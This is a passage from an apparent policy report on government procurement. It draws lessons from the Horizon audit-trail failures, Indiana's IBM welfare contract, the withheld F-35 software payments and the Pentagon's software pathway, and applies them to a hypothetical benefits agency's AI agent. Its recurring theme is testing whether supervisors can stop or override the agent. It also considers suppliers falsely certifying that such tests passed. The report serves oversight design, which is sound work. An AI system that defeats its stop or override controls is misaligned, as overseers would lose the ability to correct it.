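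The promise to fix the open faults was weaker. ICL Pathway only had to use "reasonable endeavours", even where the repair plans appeared to impose absolute duties. The agreement let the Post Office delay the rollout to further branches but gave it no right to withdraw acceptance if a target was missed. About 1,800 branches were due to have Horizon before the pause. The first rollout payment depended on the number of branches rather than on the repairs. It was £90 million, but would fall to £80 million if the rollout had reached at least 1,600 branches but fewer than 1,800 by November 13.

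Incident 376 could close even if mismatches continued, provided that the new control detected every mismatch the Post Office found for four weeks in a row. The Post Office would compare the two records each week, and ICL Pathway would pay £228,000 for this, plus £229 for every mismatch reported. Once the incident closed, ICL Pathway's own software could replace the Post Office's independent check.

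In the *Third Supplemental Agreement between POL and ICL*, both sides acknowledged that ICL Pathway had missed at least one of the November targets. According to the *Third Witness Statement of Anthony Oppenheim* (2024), the mismatch rate eventually fell to 0.06%, far below the limit. Oppenheim, who managed the contract for ICL Pathway, said the improvement came over Christmas, when the Post Office suspended changes to its product data. When the changes resumed, the error rate rose again. The measurement therefore left out a common source of errors.

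The third agreement allowed up to 20 data errors a week that ICL Pathway discovered only after the data had reached the Post Office. ICL Pathway had to correct these errors, but it did not have to tell the sub-postmaster whose account it was correcting. Where it could not establish the cause, it had to make an assumption and tell the Post Office what it had assumed.

### What the audit trail recorded

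Requirement 699 of the contract called for an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete. The trail had to cover "all Transactions and Events", according to *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023), which a Fujitsu director made on the company's behalf. Under Requirement 829, relevant information had to be admissible as evidence. Fujitsu copied the data to tape at two data centres and calculated a checksum, a number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. When staff retrieved the data, they recalculated the checksum and compared it with the original.

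The Post Office could obtain the data by sending Fujitsu an audit record query. A Fujitsu analyst would retrieve the files, copy selected fields into a spreadsheet and mail it to the Post Office on a disc. Sub-postmasters had no contractual right to the audit trail, Oppenheim said, so anyone accused of causing a shortfall depended on the Post Office for the evidence. Queries also took up analysts' time and server capacity. In 2008 Fujitsu staff decided to stop answering queries for a while because a search of old event logs was using the whole audit server. Until January 2004 Fujitsu kept the data for only 18 months. It then extended the period to seven years.

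The standard spreadsheet fields included the user, counter, time, product and value of each transaction, but did not show whether the software had worked properly. Checking this might require help desk call records and engineers' fault records, which the procedure for extracting audit data did not cover.

The two contract requirements, as Oppenheim and Patterson describe them, also did not expressly oblige the supplier to mark its changes to branch data as its own. Fujitsu's support staff could correct this data remotely, and Richard Roll, a former member of that staff, told the inquiry how they did it. His evidence shocked Oppenheim, who said that if staff had made corrections under a sub-postmaster's identity, they would have corrupted the audit trail and made it unsafe to use in prosecutions.

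The Post Office had noticed at least one weakness in the evidence terms before acceptance. Incident 370 seems to have concerned a gap in the support that ICL Pathway had to give prosecutions. It was graded low, so it could not block acceptance. Oppenheim said he had concentrated on the high and medium faults. He also said he did not believe the Post Office had told him it intended to prosecute sub-postmasters.

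### The records in court

In 2003 Fujitsu supplied data on a branch at Forest Gate, with a witness statement that it presented the information "in exactly the same way as the data held in the archive". The analyst who had made the statement was unavailable for the trial the following June, so a colleague, Penelope Thomas, extracted the data again. A comparison showed that the first set was incomplete, which Fujitsu might never have noticed if the witness had not changed. One retrieval had been too large for the audit server, which had randomly dropped 11,135 entries.

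Thomas, who supplied the fuller data, said in the *Signed witness Statement of Penelope Anne Thomas* that the archive recorded when each transaction happened, "who caused it to happen and the outcome". But the extracts identified the user who was logged on, who was not necessarily the person who had caused the transaction.

Some transactions never reached the archive. In late 2007 a branch reported an unexplained gain of £465.73, which Fujitsu traced to a conflict between two programs. One program locked the branch's message store for 30 seconds during its end-of-day work. If a clerk was balancing the accounts at that moment, the balancing program timed out after ten seconds and discarded its entries, but the clerk's screen showed that the balancing had succeeded. Fujitsu at first decided not to fix the problem because it was rare.

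A year later, Fujitsu drafted an explanation of the fault for its standard witness statement and sent it to the Post Office. After an exchange with the Post Office's head of criminal law, the Post Office's casework manager replied that statements should go out as usual, without the new paragraphs. Fujitsu then checked 195 queries and found 27 instances of the lock. It believed none of them had affected a branch's accounts. The standard statement did not mention the fault, so the defence had no reason to question that conclusion.

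In June 2010 Thomas found that about a third of the query results from a new version of Horizon contained duplicate transactions. Fujitsu had supplied affected data in two prosecutions, *R v Misra* and *R v Hosi*. According to Patterson, Fujitsu's commercial director worried that the Post Office might consider the problem serious and "delay acceptance" of the new version. The pending acceptance gave Fujitsu a reason, at least briefly, to keep quiet about a fault in the audit records. An engineer insisted that Fujitsu tell the Post Office because the data was evidence, and Fujitsu did so within days.

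Patterson conceded that Fujitsu could not confirm that the query data alone was enough for a sub-postmaster to tell whether Horizon was working correctly. In one civil case, against Lee Castleton of the Marine Drive branch, nobody can now check part of the evidence against the original because Fujitsu no longer has the archived data for the day in question.

### Testing whether an outsider can reconstruct an event

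A contract can require a supplier to keep logs without ensuring that an independent person can reconstruct an event from them. Requirement 699 mainly protected the data after Horizon had recorded it. A matching checksum shows that the data has not changed since Fujitsu archived it, but not that the software recorded every transaction under the right user's name or that an analyst later extracted them all.

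A reconstruction test in 1999 could have shown whether Horizon's records were good enough to explain a discrepancy. The Post Office could have had its own staff run a test branch for a week, count the cash and keep a separate record on paper and video. The staff would have staged a frozen terminal in the middle of a sale, a broken connection, a theft from the till and a remote correction by ICL Pathway's support staff. An outside accountant who did not know what had been staged would then have tried to explain the week's accounts, using only the records available to a sub-postmaster and with no help from ICL Pathway. Horizon would have passed only if the accountant's explanation matched the separate record and identified who or what had caused each discrepancy. The test would have included a theft because the accountant should also be able to tell from the records when the software is not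 to blame.

Horizon would almost certainly have failed. The accountant would have had no right to the audit trail. Even with access, the accountant could have mistaken a correction made under the sub-postmaster's identity for the sub-postmaster's own work.

The test should also use old records, retrieved from the archive by two people working separately. Comparing their results could have revealed the sort of omission that affected the Forest Gate data, and the retrieval would have checked that the tapes were readable. In 2001 Fujitsu discovered that tapes at both data centres had failed for the same six days of August 2000. It discovered this only because the Post Office had asked for the data. A courier then lost one of the tapes. Fujitsu eventually recovered most of the data from other backups and paid £150,000 to settle the claims.

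The locking fault came from a software change in 2007 and the duplicates appeared with the 2010 version, so no test in 1999 could have found either. The contract would have had to require a new reconstruction test after every major release to catch them, and those tests could still have missed a rare fault.

The benefits agency could test its AI agent the same way. For example, it might have the supplier's engineer change a payment while logged in as an agency clerk. If an inspector working from the logs attributes the change to the clerk or the AI agent, the system should fail the test even if every log is intact.

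## Performance measures in Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

A system tested only at acceptance and after each major release goes unchecked for long periods between tests. When a supplier runs an ongoing service, buyers usually cover those periods with performance measures. Performance-based contracts let the supplier choose the method, so they set a standard for each result, a way to measure it, and often a payment or deduction that depends on the score.

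In December 2006, Indiana included such performance measures in a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise the system for deciding who receives food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state ended the contract after less than three years, and the two sides spent a decade in court. The Federal Acquisition Regulation did not apply to this state contract, but a federal agency could easily write similar measures and have the same trouble with them.

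### The measures and the money

Local caseworkers had met applicants in person and guided families through the whole process. Under the new system, people applied online or by telephone, and central offices processed the paperwork. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that about 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The state still made the final decision on who was eligible.

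The contract listed eight standards for judging IBM's work, which the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) sets out in full. They included keeping to the agreed schedule, the state's own determination that the work was satisfactory, and IBM's efforts to help the state achieve its policy objectives, such as accurate and timely decisions. A separate schedule attached money to four categories:

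- service levels, which measured how accurately IBM processed cases,
- key performance indicators, which covered other matters important to the state and applicants, such as timeliness,
- milestones in the move to the new system, and
- penalties imposed by the federal government.

The service levels were to apply only once every county had the new system, which never happened. The parties agreed to apply some of the key performance indicators early. As a result, some of the deductions for slow processing took effect, but the deductions for inaccurate processing never did.

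The deductions were also tiny. IBM paid between $500 and $5,000 a month for missed targets, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the parties had not yet set some of the other amounts. The state paid IBM $437 million over about 36 months, an average of roughly $12 million a month, so even a $5,000 deduction was about 0.04% of that average. Pillsbury thought deductions this small could be worse than none because they suggest the target does not matter.

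### What happened to applicants

IBM introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007. Problems appeared immediately, but the state approved expansion, and by May 2008 the system covered 59 of Indiana's 92 counties.

Workers now took tasks from a computerised queue, so applicants spoke to a different person each time they called. Wu and Meyer, citing a 2018 book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, report that about 11,000 documents were unprocessed in December 2007 and that nearly 283,000 had gone missing by early 2009. A single missing document could be enough for a denial, and the notices did not tell applicants what the mistake was. Some people waited on hold for 20 or 30 minutes, missed the return call and received a denial for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility", according to The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*

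Staff also lost much of their power to override wrong decisions. The Nation reported that eligibility workers no longer had authority to act independently to help applicants get verified. A worker who could see that a lost fax had caused a denial apparently could not correct it. The applicant had to reapply or appeal, and either could take months.

The measures may have made this worse. Wu and Meyer, again citing Eubanks, report that call centre workers sometimes recommended premature denials so that their work would look timely. Suppose that 1,000 applications are due for a decision this month and 100 of them are stuck because of lost documents. Staff score 90% for timeliness if they leave those 100 open, but 100% if they deny them all before the deadline, even if 60 of those applicants qualify for benefits. If the applicants apply again, the deadline presumably restarts.

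Wu and Meyer estimated the overall effect by comparing counties that received the system with counties that did not, before and after its introduction. A year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15% for food stamps, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid. The recession is unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups of counties went through it. The system also caused needier people to lose benefits when recipients had to prove again that they still qualified. Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower four years after the state abandoned the system. These estimates cover the whole change and cannot separate the effect of IBM's mistakes from the effect of the state's decision to replace caseworkers with call centres.

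### Termination

For a long time, state officials said publicly that they were pleased. In an October 2008 survey, the director of the responsible division rated IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten, and in December the governor called the new system "far better than what preceded it".

In March 2009 a new head of the state agency asked IBM for a corrective action plan covering 36 problems, including long waits, misfiled documents and late decisions. IBM replied that many of the problems did not relate to any measure or performance standard in the contract, though it agreed to work on them. Soon after the parties agreed on a plan in July, the federal Medicaid agency complained to the state about wrongful removals from the programme and denials without proper notice of appeal rights.

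The agency head said that by September IBM had improved its technology and added staff, but applications were moving no faster. The state decided to return eligibility decisions to local offices in a hybrid system. In October it gave notice that it would terminate the contract for cause in December 2009, although it could have ended the contract for its own convenience. Terminating for cause meant that the state would have to prove a material breach, one serious enough to justify ending the contract.

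### The dispute over material breach

Each side sued the other in May 2010. After a six-week trial, Judge David Dreyer ruled in 2012 that IBM had substantially performed the contract, though he said that "neither party deserves to win this case" (Law360, 2012). The state ended up owing IBM about $52 million before interest.

Dreyer accepted that some timeliness measures were "consistently missing the mark". But IBM had paid the agreed deductions, and he treated those payments as an alternative way of performing the contract. He also gave weight to the state's gains, including less fraud, lower administrative costs and a better record of moving people from welfare into work.

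Two of the three judges on the Court of Appeals of Indiana disagreed in *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp* (2014). They looked to the contract's policy objectives and found that its primary focus was to provide timely and reliable help to poor people. Because IBM had failed at that, they held that the breach was material.

In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court also ruled for the state, but it thought the appeal judges might have relied too heavily on the contract's purposes. The state could terminate the contract for a breach, or a series of breaches, that was "material considering this Agreement as a whole". The court held that when a contract sets its own standard of materiality, that standard replaces the general legal test. Under the contract, the policy objectives could not expand IBM's obligations, so they counted only where another term incorporated them, such as the standard for IBM's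 efforts to help achieve them.

The court then rejected most of Dreyer's reasoning:

- Paying the deductions did not excuse the missed targets, because the contract expressly preserved the state's right to terminate.
- The state's gains and its motives for ending the contract were irrelevant.
- IBM could not blame the recession or the floods of 2008, because it had not used the contract's procedures for seeking relief.
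- The state's dissatisfaction counted if a reasonable person would have shared it, and IBM's own executives had admitted that the state had reason to be dissatisfied.

No single failure was serious enough on its own, but the court found that together they were.

In 2017, a different trial judge set the state's damages at $128 million. She subtracted about $49.8 million that the state owed IBM, mainly for equipment and for taking over its subcontracts, and ordered IBM to pay $78,178,109. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the award in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019). Justice Slaughter dissented on most of the damages, which covered the cost of the hybrid system. He argued that IBM had never agreed to build that system and that future suppliers would either avoid the state or charge more to cover the risk. In *State of Indiana v. International Business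 Machines Corporation* (2020), the Court of Appeals of Indiana refused the state another $4.3 million in interest. That decision, issued in December, ended the last appeal eleven years after the termination.

### Good scores without an override

Indiana won with a record of IBM's missed targets, and an agency whose supplier meets every target would have a harder case. Suppose the benefits agency's AI agent decides 98% of claims on time and is almost never offline, but supervisors cannot change a wrong denial before the letter goes out. If the agency complains, the supplier can reply, as IBM did in 2009, that the problem does not relate to any measure in the contract.

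The Indiana decision does not bind federal judges, but its reasoning suggests that a general statement of purpose, such as "fair and accurate decisions", would not help the agency much if the contract barred such statements from creating obligations. A standard based on the agency's satisfaction might help more. However, the court accepted that dissatisfaction alone may not be a material breach, and Indiana could also point to IBM's missed targets and admissions.

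The agency would do better to test directly whether supervisors can override the agent. Each month, its staff could plant 50 wrong decisions among the agent's pending cases and count how many a supervisor corrects before the letters go out. Counting overrides in ordinary work would be a poor substitute, because a low number could mean either that the agent rarely errs or that staff have given up correcting it. The agency could also reduce the incentive for premature denials by treating any denial later reversed as a late decision, timed from the first application.

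Performance measures can still be useful. A supplier may change its model several times during a contract, so a clause prescribing how the software must stop could soon be out of date. A requirement that it stop within five seconds would still make sense, and the supplier could choose the best way to meet it. In HR Insider's *Service Performance Remedies In Outsourcing Agreements*, a lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault concluded from Indiana's experience that buyers should measure the parts of the service that decide whether the deal succeeds.

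The state itself chose to replace face-to-face meetings with remote applications, following a model from Texas, and IBM later argued that this plan was the real problem. The case therefore doesn't show that leaving the method to the supplier was the mistake. Although the timeliness measures had faults, they provided some of the state's best evidence in court. Pillsbury suggested that a buyer should also have an explicit right to terminate if, for example, the supplier misses the same target three months in a row. With such a right, Indiana could have avoided much of the argument over whether IBM's breach was material.

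### Federal remedies after acceptance

A federal agency that discovers a broken override after acceptance has several possible remedies, subject to the rules that make acceptance largely final. Under the standard clause for fixed-price services, it can require the supplier to redo defective work at no extra charge. If that cannot fix the defect, the agency can require the supplier to make future work meet the contract's requirements and can reduce the price to reflect the lower value of what it received.

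The supplier of the benefits agent could reprocess wrongly denied claims, but it could not retroactively give supervisors the control they had lacked. The agency would have to put a price on that loss, and the supplier could argue that the override was worth nothing in a month when nobody needed it. A deduction fixed in advance would avoid this argument, provided it was much larger than Indiana's.

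Any warranty the agency has should expressly cover faults that the supplier introduces by changing the model, since a warranty limited to the product as delivered might not cover them.

The agency can also terminate for default, usually after giving the supplier a chance to correct the failure. Under the standard fixed-price clause, the supplier then owes the extra cost of buying a replacement. But if a judge later finds that the supplier was not in default, the termination ordinarily becomes a termination for the government's convenience, and the government has to pay for work done and certain other costs. An agency that depends on the agent to pay benefits may have nothing to replace it with.

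### The False Claims Act and continued payment

The False Claims Act punishes suppliers that knowingly submit false or misleading claims for payment to the federal government. It allows triple damages and a penalty for each false claim, and whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. A supplier acts knowingly if it knows the claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the truth. A supplier that falsely reports that an AI agent passed its stop test and then invoices for the agent could therefore owe far more than the cost of repairing it.

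The falsehood must also be material. The US Supreme Court explained this requirement in Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), which concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her parents alleged that the clinic had billed Medicaid for care by staff who lacked the required qualifications and supervision. The court held that a bill can be misleading if it makes specific representations about a service but omits the supplier's failure to meet a material requirement.

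Under the Act, a falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of doing so. The court called this standard demanding. Labelling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive, and it is not enough that the government could have refused to pay had it known. Minor violations are not material. The court looked for evidence of how the government responds to violations. A rule is probably material if the government consistently refuses to pay suppliers who break it. If the government pays a claim in full while actually knowing of the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the rule is not material.

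This makes continued payment risky for the benefits agency. Suppose it learns in March that supervisors cannot override the agent, but pays the full invoice every month until December because claimants need their money. If it later sues under the Act, the supplier will cite those payments as evidence that the override never mattered. Payments made after March would damage the agency's case most, because an earlier suspicion or unproved allegation is weaker evidence of what it knew. The court did not make continued payment an absolute defence, and the agency could explain that stopping the service would have harmed claimants. But its case would be much stronger if it had objected in writing at once, set a deadline for repair and withheld whatever the contract allowed.

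The same conduct may do less to weaken an ordinary claim for breach of contract. Indiana had praised IBM and given it more work, but the state's highest court still found that IBM had materially breached the contract.

Recent settlements show the Justice Department using the Act against poor software security:

- Illumina, a biotechnology company, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ False Claims Act Priorities* (2025). The department alleged that it had sold federal agencies genomic sequencing systems whose software had security weaknesses.
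- A defence contractor and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business settled for $8.4 million in May 2025 over security requirements in Pentagon contracts, as Mayer Brown (2026) described.
- LOGZONE, a defence contractor in Alabama, agreed to pay $507,144 over security requirements in Navy contracts, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The department announced the settlement on June 18, 2026, as Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) noted.

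Such cases are still a small part of the department's work. Nine cyber settlements brought in $52 million in the 2025 fiscal year, out of a record $6.8 billion recovered under the Act, according to Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026). Few of these disputes reach a judge, so the department's theories remain largely untested in court. One theory, the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, is that a supplier can be liable even if nobody has broken into its systems. By the same reasoning, a supplier could be liable for a false statement about a stop function before anyone had needed to stop the system.

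None of the three settlements concerned whether people could control an AI system. The two defence cases depended on detailed security requirements already in the contracts, and an agency buying an AI agent would have to write its own override requirement. The agency could then require the supplier to certify the latest override test result with each invoice, so a supplier hiding a failure would have to make a specific false statement to get paid.

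## Withheld payment for the F-35 software upgrade

Withholding payment puts pressure on a supplier only if the loss matters to the supplier. In July 2023 the Pentagon went further than withholding payment and stopped accepting new F-35 fighter jets because a software upgrade was not ready. It refused them for a year, which probably makes this the strongest recent example of a buyer using acceptance as leverage. It then accepted the jets without some of their combat functions and withheld about $5 million on each.

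Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 for three US services, and 19 other countries have joined the programme. The upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), is a $1.9 billion package of hardware and software that replaces the aircraft's main computer, memory and cockpit displays. The Pentagon needs it for Block 4, a set of new weapons, sensors and electronic warfare functions. At first, the TR-3 software only had to reproduce what the older TR-2 jets could already do.

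### From refusal to conditional acceptance

Deliveries of TR-3 jets stopped in July 2023, according to the defence publisher Janes. Lockheed kept building jets and parked them at its own facilities, as GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) describes. Up to 110 were in storage before deliveries resumed, according to the aviation news site The Aviationist (2026).

The upgrade had basic faults. Test pilots found that the software did not start up reliably, and testing also revealed problems with the radar and cockpit displays. The company making the new processor delivered fewer units than planned, and they arrived late and with defects.

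By April 2024 the F-35 program office planned to accept the jets with "truncated" software. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the office's head, Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, said the program's partners had agreed on criteria for doing so and that fully combat-capable software could come more than a year later. According to *F-35 Lightning II*, the annual assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), developers made the truncated version more stable by disabling some combat functions that TR-2 jets already had. The newest jets would therefore be less useful in combat than TR-2 jets.

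The Air Force accepted the first two TR-3 jets in July 2024, with an interim test version of the software that pilots could use for training. The services had 41 by the end of September, according to DOT&E. When deliveries resumed, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe warned against thinking that the TR-3 problems were over (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*).

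The Pentagon accepted the jets conditionally and withheld payment to make Lockheed finish the work. According to Janes, the program office said publicly that it would hold the $5 million per jet until Lockheed delivered a combat-ready version. GAO describes a looser arrangement, in which the Pentagon would release portions of the money as Lockheed met certain criteria, such as validating that weapons work and completing the new processor. Program officials considered the processor mature by July 2025, so Lockheed may have earned some of the money before any jet was ready for combat.

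Lockheed's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, treated the withheld money as delayed income. He told investors in autumn 2024 that higher deliveries and "incremental withholds released" would together bring a benefit of about $300 million to $400 million, with more in 2026 and beyond, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin takes financial hit amid ongoing F35 troubles*.

### What the Pentagon received

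Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late. The average delay was 238 days, up from 61 in 2023. These figures partly reflect the government's refusal to accept jets, since a jet it declined for months counted as late once it was delivered. GAO named TR-3 as the main cause, but parts shortages also held up production. In February 2025, 52 unfinished aircraft were in storage awaiting parts.

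The backlog then cleared quickly. By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 TR-3 jets that were not combat-capable, including every jet that had been parked to wait for the software.

The software took longer. *Lockheed Martin F-35 TR3 Upgrade Approaches Combat Capability* (2025), a June article in the trade publication AIN, reported that Lockheed had completed work on TR-3 and that only the reliability of one combat function remained to be validated. But DOT&E found that by the end of September the US services had received 158 TR-3 jets, none of them combat-capable. (GAO's earlier but higher count probably includes jets for other countries.) The program office had judged the first two versions of TR-3 software unsuitable for dedicated operational testing, in which military crews fly realistic missions.

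Meanwhile, the programme continued to pay incentive fees. Under the contract for earlier jets, Lockheed could earn part of its on-time delivery fee even if a jet was up to 60 days late, and it earned a large percentage of the fee on two production lots despite late deliveries. For the lots affected by the TR-3 delays, the Pentagon's contract managers projected that Lockheed would lose nearly all of the on-time fee. The programme office then modified the contract to redirect more than $100 million of unearned fees to expanding Lockheed's software laboratories, and more than $100 million to items that included TR-3 repairs, hardware and test stands. This spending may have addressed causes of the delay, but it also made the government pay for part of the repair work. GAO said that taxpayers would have saved millions if the government had kept the unearned fees.

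Refusing jets for a year was unusual for this programme. Every production lot has included accepted aircraft that did not fully meet the contract's specifications, and jets delivered since 2018 have averaged about 40 approved departures each. By March 2025, 475 of the 830 distinct departures were still open, some after 15 years. Officials told GAO that most were low-risk and that all had plans for closure, but they couldn't supply data to support this.

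### The situation in late 2026

The public record does not make clear whether combat-capable TR-3 jets followed after September 2025. The Aviationist had no confirmation by March 2026. Schmidt's successor, Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, told senators in June that TR-3 "is not a degrader", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026). He seems to have meant that TR-3 was not keeping jets from flying missions, because in the same answer he listed software-enabled functions among the main reasons jets cannot perform all their missions. He did not mention the withheld payments in the open session. Airforce Technology reported that 13 of Britain's 47 F-35s had TR-3 and that full combat certification was not expected until 2027.

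Acceptance also meant that the problem showed up in the Air Force's readiness record instead of Lockheed's delivery record. The share of time that US F-35s could perform at least one assigned mission fell to 44% in fiscal 2025, and the share for all assigned missions fell to 25%. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that Air Force officials attributed that year's decline partly to accepting jets whose software was late, and also to scarce parts and corrosion work.

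Masiello confirmed that the Marine Corps had since accepted six F-35s without radars because it preferred to wait for a new model. Military Times (2026) reported that the programme had by then fielded 22 of the 55 planned Block 4 functions.

In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more jets, subject to congressional approval and funding. Lockheed promised to spend at least $7 billion of its own money on the programme, according to *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (Scanlon, 2026). That is far more than the Pentagon ever withheld over TR-3. A buyer of F-35s probably has more leverage while negotiating a large order than when refusing finished jets.

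### Why the refusal ended

Program officials told GAO that leaving potentially more than 100 aircraft parked at Lockheed's facilities was too risky. GAO agreed that the arrangement was unusual, because the military normally spreads such aircraft across many bases, and damage at one site could have affected many of them. Officials also said accepting the jets gave the services aircraft for training and let Lockheed work on the software's stability.

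The Air Force needed the aircraft too. At the end of 2023, *New in 2024* (Losey, 2023) reported that the delays could hurt its ability to manage units worldwide. But it could do without the missing combat functions for a time, because more than 650 older US jets did not have the problem. The services wanted new airframes sooner than they needed finished software, so a partial product was attractive.

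Only Lockheed could readily complete the software, so the usual remedy of hiring another company and charging the original supplier was of little use. Returning to the older software was apparently impractical too, because the new jets already had TR-3 hardware. The Pentagon also kept planning for high production rates while TR-3 was unfinished, which GAO said contributed to the need to accept incomplete jets. Each month of refusal therefore added to the number of parked jets. Slowing orders would have eased the pressure to accept unfinished jets, but it could have raised costs and hurt the programme's 1,900 American suppliers, many of them small businesses.

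The two sides' explanations suggest that more financial pressure might not have produced the software much sooner, because adding laboratories and test aircraft takes time. Masiello (2026) said in *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* that for years "software complexity outpaced available integration and test capacity". Schmidt had earlier pointed to unstable software, an ageing fleet of test aircraft and late hardware. Lockheed said it had increased testing capacity and oversight of the processor's maker.

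### How small the withhold was

The $5 million withheld per jet was a small share of the jet's price. By GAO's figures, the Pentagon expects to spend $393.8 billion to buy 2,470 aircraft, an average of about $159 million each, so the amount withheld was about 3%. That average probably includes spare parts and other equipment. *Record 191 F-35 Deliveries in 2025*, from the investment site Rallies, reported a $24 billion deal for 296 later jets, or about $81 million each. The $5 million was about 6% of that price, which probably excludes the engine because the Pentagon buys it from another company.

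Even 6% overstates the financial pressure on Lockheed, because it could expect to receive the money eventually. If a company's cost of capital is 6% a year, waiting a year for $5 million costs it $300,000, less than 0.4% of the price of an $81 million jet. Waiting a year for the full $81 million would cost almost $4.9 million, about 16 times as much. Military suppliers often receive some payment during production, so the real difference was probably smaller, but accepting the jets still removed most of Lockheed's financial reason to hurry.

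Across 174 jets, the withheld payments would have totaled $870 million before any releases. At the same 6% rate, receiving all of it a year late would cost Lockheed about $52 million. The program office redirected roughly four times that $52 million in unearned fees, although Lockheed had to use the money for specified work.

### Making a withhold work for a stop function

The benefits agency would face a harder version of this problem. Pilots know they need working weapons, but claims staff could use an AI agent for months without noticing that its stop command fails, and would have little reason to press for a repair. If the agency had no other supplier, it would also be reluctant to switch the agent off.

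Suppose the agent costs $10 million and the agency withholds 6%, or $600,000, until the stop function passes its test. A year's delay costs the supplier about $36,000 in interest, less than it might earn by assigning its engineers to another customer. The agency could instead make part of the loss permanent. If it has to pay staff $150,000 a month to approve payments by hand until the agent can be stopped safely, the contract could let it deduct that amount every month, or $1.8 million over a year. The deduction needs to reflect a real expense because American courts generally do not enforce contract terms that punish a supplier rather than estimate the buyer's loss.

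The agency should release the money only when the whole stop function works. Paying a portion for a finished component, as the Pentagon agreed to do for the processor, would reward progress but leave the agency with an agent it still could not stop. Someone other than the supplier should decide whether the agent has passed, because Lockheed and the test office disagreed so widely in 2025.

The evidence needs to come from automatic records. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset their mission systems in flight, but the maintenance system does not log these resets and pilots have tended not to report them all, so official figures overstate the aircraft's reliability. An agency that relied on clerks to report failed stop commands could likewise overstate how reliably its AI system stops. Agencies should also repeat the full test on every new version. DOT&E reported that testers of the latest TR-2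 software filed 17 deficiency reports in a year, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

Until the agent passes, the agency could accept it for limited use, much as the Air Force used its new jets for training. The agent could work on copies of old claims or prepare payments that a clerk must approve. The contract should bar the agency from extending the agent to more offices or buying more capacity during this period, and from redirecting any bonus the supplier has failed to earn. The agency would also need to keep its old claims process running so that it could reject the agent outright if the supplier never repaired it.

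## Project Maven and the Pentagon's software pathway

The government takes ownership of each F-35 only once, so an official has a clear moment to refuse it. Software may change every few weeks, with no single delivery to accept or reject. The Pentagon's procedure for buying software this way is called the software acquisition pathway. It gives the buyer many chances to stop a bad release, but most of those chances depend on requirements that each programme has to write for itself.

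### Users, releases and value assessments

The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), or Instruction 5000.87, covers custom software, including software inside weapons. A programme starts with a planning phase. To leave it, the programme must have a statement of what users need, a user agreement, an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate. A senior official called the decision authority checks these documents before full development begins.

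The user agreement is a commitment between the program manager, who runs the purchase, and the sponsor, who represents the users and their budget. It reserves time for users to try the software and comment on it. It also assigns responsibility for deciding which features come first, whether users accept a release, and whether it is ready for operations.

Developers then build a minimum viable product, an early version for users to criticise. If that version is too limited for real work, they go on to build a minimum viable capability release, the first version fit for operations. An application must reach this point, and undergo an operational test, within a year of the programme first committing money to its development. New releases follow at least once a year, and the Pentagon encourages more frequent ones.

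Agile development teams, which work in short cycles like this, usually keep a "definition of done", a checklist that every piece of work must satisfy before the team counts it as finished. Instruction 5000.87 doesn't use the phrase. Its nearest equivalent is a rule that each feature comes with its own acceptance criteria. A checklist would be safer for a stop function, because the feature's own criteria apply when the team builds it, but a later change to something else could break the stop function.

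Programmes should automate their tests as much as is practical, including user acceptance tests, and give the scripts and results to government testers. The decision authority approves the test strategy. For programmes on its oversight list, the Pentagon's operational test office, which lost much of its staff in 2025, gives final approval. Once the software is in use, the sponsor and users carry out a value assessment at least once a year to judge whether the improvements were worth the money.

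### Acceptance by users and acceptance under the contract

Instruction 5000.87 defines two kinds of acceptance. User acceptance means that operational users have verified, in realistic conditions, that the software can meet their stated needs. Operational acceptance happens when a military unit decides to use the software in operations. Neither is contractual acceptance, and neither transfers ownership or ends the government's right to complain about defects. The instruction mentions contractual acceptance mainly in relation to intellectual property, because officials have to check the markings that restrict how the government may use the code.

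A unit could therefore rely on a release for months without anyone clearly accepting or rejecting it under the contract. With a new release every two weeks, a contracting officer who wanted to reject one would have to act quickly, since the law may imply acceptance when the government doesn't give timely notice of rejection.

The contract could resolve this, but a 2025 order made standard contract terms less likely to apply. In the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole department to use the pathway as its "preferred" route for developing software. Where the law allows, programmes on the pathway should by "default" choose suppliers and sign agreements using commercial solutions openings, which invite companies to propose their own answers to a problem, and other transaction agreements.

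Because these agreements fall outside most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a programme that follows the order may get no contractual acceptance procedure from either the pathway or the standard clauses. Hegseth also barred the services and defence agencies from adding restrictive guidance on the use of these agreements beyond what statute requires. An individual programme could still include a stop test, but a rule requiring one in every agreement might conflict with the memo.

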